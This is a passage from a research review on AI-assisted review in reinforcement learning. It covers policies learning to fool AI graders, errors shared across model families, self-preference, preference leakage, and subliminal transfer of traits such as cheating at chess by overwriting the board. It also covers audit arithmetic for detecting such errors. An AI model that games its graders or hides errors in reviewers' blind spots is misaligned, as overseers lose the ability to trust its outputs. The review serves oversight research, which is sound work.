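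Mistakes about a whole kind of question spread much further. Before training, the Llama model correctly answered twelve training questions about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic. Yue and Vance set their graders to be strict so that the model would learn to admit uncertainty. At its strictest setting, one grader accepted only answers to which it gave more than a 98% probability of being correct. It gave "Rome" 96%, and it rejected eleven of the twelve correct answers. A separate test included 187 questions about the capitals of former states that the model had answered correctly before training. After training, it answered "I don't know" to 98% of them, but it still answered nearly all the questions about present-day capitals.

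To check that the twelve verdicts caused this, Yue and Vance copied another grader's rejections and changed only its verdicts on those twelve answers. The Llama model refused 31% of the test questions about former-state capitals when none of the twelve answers were rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all twelve were. The effect didn't require a very strict grader. With a grader that accepted as many answers overall as the answer key did, switching the twelve verdicts from accept to reject raised refusals from 5% to 90%.

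The policy also went further than its graders. Under the strictest setting, the Llama model refused to give between 62% and 95% of the former-state capitals that its own grader would have accepted. The grader was somewhat more likely to reject answers about former states, and training turned that tendency into something close to a rule. When the researchers prevented the model from saying "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to give, so it had not forgotten them. Its accuracy and overall refusal rate did not reveal the problem, because both were about the same as after training with equally strict random rejections.

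### False rejections and false approvals

The twelve verdicts were false rejections, which led the policy to withhold correct answers. False approvals are the main concern with AI-assisted review, but a policy may generalise from them less easily across questions of the same kind. In Yue and Vance's data, a grader that wrongly rejected one correct answer to a question tended to reject other correct answers to it too. Its false approvals depended more on the particular answer, so the policy had less of a pattern to learn.

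A weaker version of the same effect did appear for false approvals. On one dataset, in 18 of 20 comparisons between graders, policies answered new questions more often when their own grader would have accepted a wrong answer and the other grader would not. The policies carried over a greater tendency to answer certain questions, but not the particular wrong answers that had earned rewards.

Reviewing mistakes about the form of an answer spread more easily to new questions because the policy can use the same form for any question. When Yue and Vance made a grader accept most long wrong answers, the policy gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. The table shows how much of a mistake's effect on the training questions also appeared on new ones.

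| The grader's mistake | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers with no visible pattern | 0.01 |
| Accepts wrong answers that other graders reject | 0.09 |
| Accepts wrong answers that other graders also accept | 0.26 |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejects right answers on certain kinds of question | 0.77–0.87 |

Wrong answers that all the graders accepted carried over more than those that only one accepted. The form of the answer and the kind of question accounted for half to two thirds of what the graders shared. An error that many reviewers miss is therefore more worrying than its frequency alone suggests, because it is more likely to involve something the policy can repeat elsewhere.

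A grader's preference for one form of answer can also be useful. On one dataset, a grader led the Llama model to answer in full sentences, and the model then got right a third of the questions it had previously got wrong. Presumably writing more gave it a better chance of recalling the answer.

The path-prefix bug is closer to a form than to a single fact, because a policy can repeat it in any program that handles files. Approval in one task could therefore encourage the bug in many others. Yue and Vance did not test this. Their questions had answers of a few words, and a penalty kept the policy close to its starting point. They also tried a task about refusing requests, but could not tell whether blind spots would spread there because the graders' rejections didn't fall into categories.

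### A jury with the same doubt

Using several graders did not solve the problem. Yue and Vance trained policies on the majority verdict of five AI models, set to be as strict as a single strict grader. This jury was better than any of its members at telling right answers from wrong, but it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers about former states. The policies refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known.

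The graders came from different companies but often wrongly rejected the same answers. When one of the four main graders wrongly rejected an answer on this dataset, at least two of the other three rejected it too in 76% to 88% of cases. A vote removes mistakes that only one or two members make but keeps those that most members share. A less strict jury rejected only two to four of the twelve answers, so it might have caused less harm, but Yue and Vance did not train a policy with it.

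### How good the grader is

A better grader should leave fewer mistakes to exploit, but it is less clear whether the grader's absolute ability matters more than its ability relative to the policy's. If relative ability matters more, graders will have to improve as policies do. Wang (2026) tested this in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* by training policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics. The graders saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. In 11 of the 12 combinations of policy and grader, the grader was at least as large as the policy.

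The share of wrong answers that the grader accepted rose in all 12 combinations. This directly measures concentration, though with an AI grader in place of a team. The table gives the results for the smaller policy with five of the graders. Wang set each grader's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers before training.

| Grader | False-positive rate, before → late in training | Policy's accuracy on new problems, before → after |
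|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 44.9% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 26.5% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16.1% → 47% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.2% → 76% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 26.8% → 89% | 33% → 21% |

Under the largest Qwen grader, the policy solved as many new problems as before, but its wrong answers during training were about three times as likely to pass. One problem was to find the total number of pictures that three people had drawn. The larger policy worked out each person's number correctly but wrote 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 instead of 41, and the grader accepted the answer. In an earlier self-play experiment by Zhou, acceptance had already risen without any gain in accuracy.

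As a control, Wang rewarded the policies for correct answers instead. The larger policy improved by about five percentage points on new problems, so its failure to improve under AI graders was due to the graders. The smaller policy showed no clear improvement even when rewarded for correct answers, so its flat accuracy under the largest Qwen grader could have had another cause.

Wang measured a grader's ability by how reliably it scored right answers above wrong ones before training. Across the 12 combinations, the policy tended to fool better graders less, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation with the gap in ability between grader and policy was weaker, at −0.30, and could easily have been due to chance.

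Wang had also chosen two comparisons in advance to distinguish between the two explanations. In one, the smaller policy with a 3-billion-parameter grader had a larger gap than the larger policy with a 7-billion-parameter grader. If the gap mattered most, the first grader's false-positive rate should have risen no faster than the second's. Instead, it rose halfway from its starting value to 100% in about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the second grader. The other comparison also suggested that the gap did not matter most.

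These results favour the grader's own ability as the explanation, but they don't settle the question. Wang calculated the gap from the grader's ability and the policy's accuracy, so with only two policies, the gap and the grader's ability are closely related. The 12 combinations were too few to separate their effects statistically. The only grader smaller than its policy solved about as many problems as the policy and came from a different model family. It accepted 99% of wrong answers late in training, but the grader Wang compared it with accepted 98%, which left almost no room to see a difference. A policy much more capable than its reviewer, the case that matters most for future oversight, is largely untested here.

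Wang also looked for a measurement that would predict, before training, how badly a policy would fool a grader. On three new graders, the best of eight candidates did no better than the simple measure of ability. The simple measure ranked all three correctly, but a random ordering would be correct one time in six.

Ability before training also leaves a lot unexplained. The graders with 7 or 8 billion parameters in the table ended up with very different false-positive rates, although the Llama and OLMo graders started at almost the same level. Wong and colleagues similarly found that the four AI judges they used as monitors performed about equally well on a fixed test, but the more capable models lost less accuracy during training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the policy exploited the fine-tuned grader more often than the less accurate original. Wang limits the finding about ability to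 general-purpose models not trained specifically as graders.

### When a person gives the verdict

A person would not accept a lone brace as the answer to a mathematics problem, and would probably become suspicious if the same odd phrase appeared in every output. The AI graders in these studies stayed fixed during training, while human reviewers can notice a trick and start rejecting it. Human review should therefore rule out many of the stranger mistakes. The remaining mistakes are likely to look like normal work, such as a plausible program with one wrong condition, or Wang's solution with one wrong sum.

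Reviewers also differ in what they notice. Suppose the assistant never flags the path-prefix bug, but half of the reviewers notice it anyway, so the team approves programs with the bug 50% of the time. That may not stop the bug from spreading. On an easy task where the team approves 90% of all programs, programs with the bug earn less reward than average, so it becomes rarer. But if the task is hard and the team approves only 30%, they earn more than average and the bug can spread. To prevent that, reviewers would have to catch the bug more than 70% of the time on the tasks where they probably depend most on the assistant.

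RLHF usually adds a reward model, but none of the four studies trained one on a reviewer's verdicts. A reward model might average out scattered reviewing mistakes but turn repeated approvals of one coding habit into a general preference for it, much as Yue and Vance's policies did. This would make exposure harder to estimate, because the team's approval rate would no longer determine how often the policy earned a reward.

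A person can also protect the policy from an assistant that is too strict. The contractors who worked with CriticGPT removed many of its false complaints, and a reviewer who knew that Rome was the right answer could overrule a doubtful grader. Reviewers can do this only if they know the subject. If an assistant regularly objected to correct uses of an unfamiliar programming library, and reviewers accepted its objections because they didn't know the library either, the policy might learn to avoid the library.

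## When the assistant and the trained model share a family or training data

A reviewer who doesn't know the subject depends on the assistant to find errors. Developers often build the assistant from the same family of models as the policy, meaning models from one developer with a similar design and overlapping training data, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 models or Alibaba's Qwen models. This is convenient but could weaken review in several ways. The two models might make the same mistakes from the start. The assistant might rate outputs that resemble its own more highly, or habits might pass between the models through text that one of them wrote. And if the developer updates both models together, their behavior could drift in the same direction.

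Nearly all the evidence comes from AI graders or benchmark tests with no human reviewer. It can show which errors an assistant is likely to miss, but a person might still catch some of them, because Shi and colleagues found that unassisted people shared fewer errors with a model than another model did.

### The same mistakes from the start

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that 71 language models on one leaderboard gave to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

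Shared family explains only a small part of models' agreement on errors. On the second leaderboard, sharing a developer raised this agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by another 7.6. Two models of average accuracy that shared neither agreed about 40% of the time. On the first leaderboard, a typical increase in either model's accuracy raised agreement by more than twice as much as sharing a developer did.

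Raw agreement can be misleading, because two accurate models often agree simply by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured similarity with an adjustment for chance:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*_obs is how often the two models would agree if each drew its answers from its own probabilities. *c*_exp is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree if each spread its errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If they were unrelated, they would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option 1.3% of the time, so *c*_exp would be 65.3%. If they actually agree 75% of the time, their similarity is 0.28. A similarity of zero would mean that they agree no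 more often than their accuracies imply.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy. The rise was steeper for models trained to follow instructions, and harder questions did not seem to explain much of it. Kim and colleagues found the same trend with their simpler measure. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, so they don't show whether the trend has continued. If it has, an assistant from another developer is a less independent check than it used to be.

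Models also make similar errors in forecasting, though the evidence is less clear. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to predict 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Some of that correlation comes from the events themselves, because all forecasters make similar errors when an outcome surprises everyone.

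A grader without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it will probably accept a wrong answer from the policy if it would have given the same one. Goel and colleagues had nine graders judge free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 exam-style questions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% correct against 41%). After adjustment for accuracy, all nine graders still gave higher scores to models that made errors similar to their own, both within and across families, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. A developer choosing an assistant would therefore learn more from measuring how its errors overlap with the policy's than from checking who made it.

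The result is a correlation, and Goel and colleagues point out that proving causation would require making a model less similar without making it worse. They also found, across 12 pairs of models, that the larger model gained more from training on the smaller one's labels when the two had been less similar beforehand.

### A preference for familiar outputs

A grader may also overrate its own work, a bias known as self-preference. This bias is hard to measure because the grader's own answer may actually be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compares how a model ranks its own answer to a medical question with how outside AI graders rank the same answer. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside graders did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so most of it must come from the text itself. *Who Judges Matters*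 (2026) cites earlier work that links self-preference to how predictable a grader finds a text. That link would lead a grader to favour any text similar to what it would have written.

It is less clear whether the preference extends to other models in the same family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, graders favoured answers from their family about as much as they favoured their own, but the family figure included the graders' own answers, so it can't isolate a family effect. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle both images and text, found signs of favouritism in nine of 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models.

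Other studies did not find that AI graders favor answers from their own family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared AI and human scores for answers from three models, then subtracted whatever all the unrelated graders had in common. No family showed a significant preference for its own answers, and the largest difference was 0.035 standard deviations. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) also reports no detectable extra preference for a model's own text. If graders mostly share a taste for text written by any AI model, as that paper's title suggests, choosing an assistant from another family would not help much.

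All these studies tested graders. An assistant with a self-preference might write milder critiques of familiar-looking work, but none of them measured that.

### What passes through training data

Developers often train one model on text written by another. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes the model that wrote the text a biased judge of the model trained on it. They fine-tuned two copies of a small model, one on 30,000 answers by GPT-4o and the other on Gemini 1.5's answers to the same prompts. Then they had GPT-4o and Gemini judge the two copies against each other.

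The score is the percentage by which a copy's win rate under its related grader exceeds its average win rate under both graders. If a copy wins 62% of comparisons judged by the model that wrote its training data and 38% of those judged by the other model, its average is 50%. Its score is 24%, because 62% is 24% higher than 50%. The table shows how the score changed with the relationship between the grader and the model that wrote the training data.

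| Relationship | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer trained on the grader's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same developer but a different series | 2.8% |

A direct link through training data therefore mattered much more than belonging to the same model family. The effect also depended on which models Li and colleagues paired, and it was close to zero when the two teachers were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

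In another version of the experiment, the small models learned from the larger models' preferences between pairs of answers, which is closer to training on approval. The score fell to 5.2%. This result is somewhat reassuring, but the small models learned from a fixed set of comparisons, so they could not keep searching for outputs that the grader rated highly.

The graders could not recognise which answers came from the models they had taught. A simple classifier could tell three such models apart 82% of the time, so each must have picked up a recognisable style. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic features roughly halved the leakage score in the comparison between GPT and Gemini. Leakage was weakest on mathematics and stronger on writing and programming, where more than one answer may be acceptable. Much of it therefore seems to reflect the graders' taste, and it may not make them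 much more likely to overlook an arithmetic error.

Training data can also carry traits that no reader could find in it. In an experiment on this effect, called subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues had a model instructed to love owls write lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference passed between models built on the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

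*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love owls shifts the first model's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A copy of the model can reproduce those changes by learning the same shift, which also makes it love owls. In a different model, the same trait corresponds to a different shift, with different effects on numbers. Blank and colleagues found that applying Qwen's shifts to Qwen made it better at predicting Qwen's numbers, but applying the corresponding OLMo shifts to OLMo, a model from another developer, made it worse at predicting them.

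Dubiński and colleagues showed that more worrying traits can spread this way. They steered a Qwen model to cheat at chess, for example by overwriting the board, and had it write number sequences. A developer inspecting those sequences would have found nothing about chess, but a second copy trained on them tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

However, the effect may be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that adds a small set of adjustments and needs fewer computing resources. It also generally disappeared when the instructions at the start of the prompt differed between training and testing. Blank and colleagues also saw subliminal learning only with LoRA-style training, which Dubiński and colleagues used.

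In ordinary AI-assisted review, the policy never trains on the assistant's text, so hidden traits have little chance to pass between them. The risk is greater if the assistant also teaches the policy. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested a method in which the student writes the text and learns from the teacher's word-by-word probabilities. Misaligned behaviour passed to the student even after the researchers filtered the samples. Using a different base model for the assistant than for the policy seems a sensible precaution for developers who train this way.

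### What a related reviewer can catch

There is also a case for using a related assistant, because it may know much of what the policy knows, including why an output is wrong. Reviewing draws on that knowledge in a way that writing may not. Saunders and colleagues had a similar hope in their early work on critiques at OpenAI.

Blain and Noiseux (2026) give a more recent example in *Broken by Default*. They asked AI models for code in security-sensitive areas and used a mathematical solver to prove that some of the programs were vulnerable. When they asked the models to review 89 of these programs that the models themselves had written, the models identified 70 (78.7%) as vulnerable. Telling the models to write secure code had lowered the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%. So when writing code, the models often didn't use knowledge that they used when reviewing it.

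Every program in that test was vulnerable, so the test didn't measure how often the models raise false alarms about safe code. It also included no reviewers from other model families for comparison. If a developer trained a model on that model's own security reviews, the errors most likely to survive training would be vulnerabilities like those in the 19 programs it failed to flag.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared self-review with review by a model from another family. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 competition problems, then reviewed their own programs and each other's. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return a final version. The table shows how many final programs passed hidden tests.

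| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Codex got 33 problems wrong. Claude repaired 26 of these programs and Codex repaired 21, so most of the benefit did not require a reviewer from a second model family. Claude got ten problems wrong, and each reviewer repaired three of those programs. But Codex broke 13 of Claude's working programs, while Claude broke three of them. Claude, the stronger programmer, was the better reviewer of both models' programs. In AI-assisted review, a person could have dismissed some of Codex's harmful changes if they could tell that the original program worked.

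Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found a clearer benefit from combining different models as reviewers. A Claude model wrote the 30 pieces of software, documentation and presentation text used in the test, which contained 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. This was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. A lightweight model from another family did no better than Claude alone. The test may also understate the problem with self-review, because the planted errors are not necessarily ones that Claude would make and then overlook.

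*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested AI auditors on errors that a small Claude model had made itself while writing short Python functions. The auditors read each function eight times. An OpenAI model objected strongly enough to block 30.0% of the faulty functions and 16.0% of the correct ones, while a more capable Claude model blocked about 4% of the faulty functions and 3.3% of the correct ones. When Dong counted any criticism, however minor, the Claude model flagged more of the faulty functions than the OpenAI model did, 59.1% compared with 34.5%. A person reading the critiques might act on the minor comments too, so a ranking based only on blocked code could mislead a developer choosing an assistant.

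The small Claude model reviewed scientific code it had written. When the test's instructions were clearest, it flagged about 26% of its faulty programs and 18% of its correct ones, while the OpenAI auditor flagged 73% and 36%. This is the strongest result here for using a reviewer from another model family. But the small model may have been a weaker reviewer in general, and the two models also ran with different sampling settings.

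### One model as policy and grader

Unlike these code reviews, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained a model on the verdicts, using Qwen models and grade-school mathematics. In each round, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Direct preference optimization then trained the same model to favour answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. This is a form of self-play in which the policy and the AI grader start as the same model and no human takes part.

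After two rounds of training, the model accepted 94% of its own answers to 1,319 new questions, up from 72%. In Zhou's hidden audit of the final answers, its accuracy stayed near 20%.

To test whether training had made the grader more lenient, Zhou used a frozen copy of the original model to judge pre- and post-training answers to a smaller set of 128 questions. Its false-positive rate still rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers themselves must have become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but contained arithmetic errors. Zhou didn't compare the effects of training against a frozen grader and one that keeps changing, so the experiment can't show how much updating both models together adds.

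As a control, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed. The inflated acceptance therefore came from training on the grader's verdicts, not from the training method.

### Other graders on the same answers

Zhou then showed the answers to graders that had not been used in the training. The table gives the shares of wrong and correct answers that each grader accepted before and after training. The figures for correct answers follow from the differences Zhou reports.

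| Grader | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's original model, Qwen3-4B | 65.1% → 90.6% | 96.4% → 96.5% |
| Larger relative, Qwen3-8B | 58.5% → 83.3% | 94.5% → 93.5% |
| Larger relative, Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 94.6% → 93.1% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 48.0% → 56.8% | 75.0% → 65.0% |
| Google's Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 76.4% → 91.8% | 97.1% → 96.9% |
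| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% → 55.2% | 74.9% → 63.8% |

The false-positive rate rose for every grader, including those from other families. Llama's rose least, by about nine points, but Gemma ended up accepting more wrong answers than the model that had trained on its own verdicts. These figures come from the mildest of three runs. Averaged over all three runs, the rate at which the three families together accepted wrong answers rose from 44% to 65%.

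Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma as both policy and grader. In three of five runs, Gemma's acceptance of its own wrong answers rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. When Zhou showed Qwen3-4B the answers from two of those runs, its false-positive rate rose from about 35% to 62% for one run and 64% for the other. Gemma's acceptance rate did not rise this way in the remaining two runs. Zhou tested Qwen on the answers from one of them, and its false-positive rate did not rise either. So errors that pass one family's review can also pass another's, in both directions, though training does not always produce such errors.

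A developer might try to prevent this by using a grader from the other family in the reward. When Zhou trained the Qwen policy against Llama's verdicts, acceptance still ended up about 40 percentage points above accuracy. Zhou also tried accepting an answer only if Qwen, Llama and Gemma all approved it. During that training, the share of wrong answers that passed all three rose from 41% to 73%, with no gain in accuracy. The errors the policy learned also transferred to Qwen3-14B, which took no part in the reward but went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to 85%.

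### Why a unanimous vote can fail

Requiring every grader to accept should help if each one notices different errors. The trouble comes when they all react to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half the wrong answers look careless and half look sound, and each of three graders accepts 20% of the careless ones and 80% of the sound ones. Each grader accepts 50% overall. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept

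$$0.5^3=12.5\%$$

of the wrong answers. But because they react to the same quality, they all accept

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2^3)+\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8^3)=26\%.$$

If training then changes the mix so that 90% of wrong answers look sound, this share rises to 46%, even though the grading standards are the same.

Zhou proves the general version. Let *s* be how plausible a wrong answer looks and *q*ᵢ(*s*) the chance that grader *i* accepts it. If every *q*ᵢ rises with *s*, and the graders' verdicts are otherwise independent, then

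$$E_s\left[\prod_i q_i(s)\right]\;\ge\;\prod_i E_s\left[q_i(s)\right].$$

The left side is the share of wrong answers that every grader accepts, and the right side is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Covariance between the graders' mistakes raises the share they all accept, just as it raised the joint miss rate of a human and an assistant. A majority vote has this weakness too, as does any rule under which an extra approval never turns acceptance into rejection. Under all these rules, making a wrong answer more plausible never lowers its chance of passing. Yue and Vance's jury showed a related weakness when most members doubted the same correct answers.

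The measured rates fit this account. Multiplying the three graders' false-positive rates gives the share of wrong answers that all three would accept if their errors were independent. Before training, that share was 24%, but all three actually accepted 44%. After training, it was 47%, and they accepted 55%. Shared reactions were a smaller part of the problem by then, because each grader had become easier to fool on its own.

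Adding graders can still help if one of them relies on something other than plausibility, for example by running a program or working out its own answer before judging. A human reviewer could also do this, but one who judges by how well a solution reads would have the same weakness as the AI graders.

### How far the result extends

Zhou deliberately made the task hard for the policy by requiring answers in a short, fixed format with step-by-step reasoning turned off. The same model got about 84% right on a similar set of problems when it could reason. Higher accuracy limits the gap between acceptance and accuracy, which cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. With reasoning on, the gap after self-play was only about nine points. There were far fewer wrong answers, but the grader still accepted 54% of them. On TruthfulQA, where the policy started at 89% accuracy, acceptance did not rise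 above accuracy.

The policies were also small, and each school mathematics problem has a single correct answer that is easy to check. Zhou found a similar pattern in code, in an experiment that involved no training. A Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each problem and chose the one it rated highest. Its approval of the chosen programs was 59 points higher than the share that worked, compared with 20 points when it wrote only one program. The chosen programs were hardly more likely to work than the single ones. This extends the result to code, but the experiment tested selection among existing outputs, not what a policy learns over a long training run.

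### What a different family adds

Before training, Llama accepted 17 percentage points fewer of the policy's wrong answers than the policy's own model did. Much of that advantage came from strictness, since Llama also rejected a quarter of the correct answers. Llama's acceptance rate was 27 points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, compared with 31 points for the policy's own model and 38 for Qwen3-14B, the policy's larger relative. Qwen3-14B was therefore better than either outside family at telling right from wrong answers. In Zhou's coding test, Gemma accepted 60% of the wrong programs, while Qwen3-8B, the policy's larger relative in that test, accepted 26%.

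A small change in instructions can also make a strict grader lenient. When Llama chose the best of 16 programs under a strict instruction, its approval rate was 11 percentage points below the share that worked, but under a lenient instruction it was 72 points above. A developer who compares assistants only by false-positive rate could easily mistake an assistant with a cautious prompt for an independent reviewer.

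Before training, the main benefit of a reviewer from a different family is that it may notice errors the first reviewer missed, as in Song's combined reviews. This benefit is hard to measure because the studies of code review rarely separate the effect of a different family from the effect of the reviewer's ability. They do suggest that a weak model from another family is a poor substitute for a strong one from the same family.

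After the policy was trained against its own verdicts, Llama's acceptance rate for wrong answers was 34 points lower than that of the policy's own model, twice the earlier gap. Llama would have rejected many wrong answers, but it barely distinguished them from correct ones. The difference between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers had shrunk to eight points, compared with six for the policy's own model and 17 for Qwen3-14B.

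The advantage also depends on keeping the outside model out of the reward. If Llama's acceptance rates on the full test also held for the smaller set of questions, its approval rate was about 26 points above accuracy before the policy trained against it and 40 points above afterwards. For the policy's own model, the gap on the same questions grew from about 44 points to 61. Llama remained the safer grader, but its gap grew by 14 points, compared with 17 for the policy's own model. The Llama result varied by about nine points between runs, so this three-point difference is too small to show that using a grader from another family slows the growth of the gap.

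## Detecting the shift and changing how review is done

Zhou could see approval diverge from accuracy because every mathematics problem had a known answer, which the graders never saw. Developers who rely on AI-assisted review usually lack such answers, since otherwise they could reward correctness directly. They need another way to detect whether the remaining errors are concentrating in the joint blind spot, and a way to change the review so that fewer end up there.

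### Why approval figures are not enough

As errors move into the joint blind spot, the approval rate rises and the assistant flags fewer problems. Both also happen when the policy gets better at its task. Moya and colleagues prove that, with a fixed automated checker, no analysis of the training record can distinguish the two cases. Suppose every response the checker accepts is correct in one scenario, but some accepted responses are wrong in another. The checker gives the same verdicts in both, so training produces statistically identical records of responses, rewards and updates. An alarm based on those records would go off equally often in both scenarios.

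The proof assumes that the checker accepts every correct response and that nobody adds outside knowledge about correctness. People do have such knowledge, and they can notice when outputs start to look odd. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends reading a policy's logs as well as its scores. In one case, the logs would have shown that an agent kept searching but didn't base its answers on what it found. But an error in the joint blind spot looks like normal work, so reading more outputs with the same assistant would probably not reveal it.

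Comparing reviewers helps a little. In an example from *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026), three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers, and experts accept 120 of them. This 60% success rate can't be used to estimate how many good papers are among the other 800, but the overlap between reviewers can. Excluding the papers that the third reviewer nominates, the first reviewer finds 36 good papers and the second finds six of those, or one in six. If their choices are independent, the second should also find one in six of the good papers that the first misses. The second finds 30 of those, so the first should have missed 180, including 150 that no reviewer found.

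A developer could estimate missed errors the same way. But reviewers who tend to notice the same errors will overlap more than independent ones, which makes the estimate too low. The 150 is therefore a minimum, and the real number could be much higher if the reviewers all miss the same kinds of error.

### The gap between approval and accuracy

If someone can measure true accuracy, simple arithmetic connects it to approval. The team approves some correct outputs and some wrong ones, and subtracting accuracy from the total gives

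$$\text{approval}-\text{accuracy}=(1-\text{accuracy})\times\text{FPR}-\text{accuracy}\times\text{FNR}$$

FPR is the false-positive rate and FNR is the false-negative rate, the share of correct outputs that the team rejects. In the earlier worked example of a hard task, the team approved 34.5% of outputs before training and 10% were correct, a gap of 24.5 points. After training it approved 89%, and 38% were correct. The false-positive rate had risen to 85% and the false-negative rate was still 5%, so the gap was

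$$0.62\times0.85-0.38\times0.05\approx0.51$$

or 51 points. A developer who saw only the approval rate would think the policy had become excellent.

The gap can be small even when the team approves many of the wrong outputs. Suppose 80% of outputs are correct, and the team approves 40% of the wrong ones and rejects 10% of the correct ones. The two kinds of mistake cancel out, so approval is also 80% and the gap is zero. The gap can also shrink as errors become more concentrated. In the example of the 1,000 programs, it fell from 1.7 points to 1.6 while the false-positive rate rose from 17% to 40%, because there were far fewer errors to miss. A developer therefore needs to know the false-positive rate as well as the gap.

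The formula is also useful before training. Zhou multiplied each AI grader's initial false-positive rate by the share of answers that were wrong, and the product ranked the experimental settings by how much self-play later inflated approval. The ranking is a guide to where to look first, but only measurements during training can show what happened.

### What a hidden audit requires

A hidden audit can establish the truth through tests that reviewers never see, through later outcomes such as crash reports, or through experts working without a time limit or critiques from the assistant. Later outcomes are easy to collect but slow to arrive, and some bugs may never cause a visible failure. Experts are expensive and can share the reviewers' blind spots, particularly if they use the same assistant.

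Tests can pass faulty programs and fail correct ones. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) compares faulty automated checkers with stricter ones, and cautions that a strict checker with no false positives on the cases tried may still have them on others. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 cases in which a program had earned a reward but failed stricter tests. The program was actually wrong in only about 48% of them. In the rest, the stricter test was defective, used an input that the task did not allow, or ran out of time. The estimate started at 69% and fell as the researchers corrected for such cases. An audit that trusted the stricter tests would have counted about twice as many errors as there were.

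The number of audits depends on how rare the errors are. If a share *w* of approved outputs is wrong, *n* random audits find at least one error with probability

$$1-(1-w)^n$$

If 5% of approved outputs are wrong, 59 audits give a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The table also shows the expert time needed if each audit takes 50 minutes, about as long as CriticGPT's contractors spent on a critique.

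| Approved outputs that are wrong | Audits for a 95% chance of finding one | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 49 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 249 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 2,500 hours |

A company that trains large models can easily afford 49 hours of expert time. But finding one error does not show that errors are becoming more common. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, a developer would need about 430 audits before the rise and another 430 after it.

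Auditing only approved outputs can also miss concentration. In the example of the 1,000 programs, the share of approved programs that were wrong fell from 1.9% to 1.6% even though the false-positive rate rose. A developer can see that rise only by also counting the errors that the team caught. If the team rarely rejects correct work, the number of rejections is a good estimate of the number of errors caught, and most of the auditing can focus on approved outputs.

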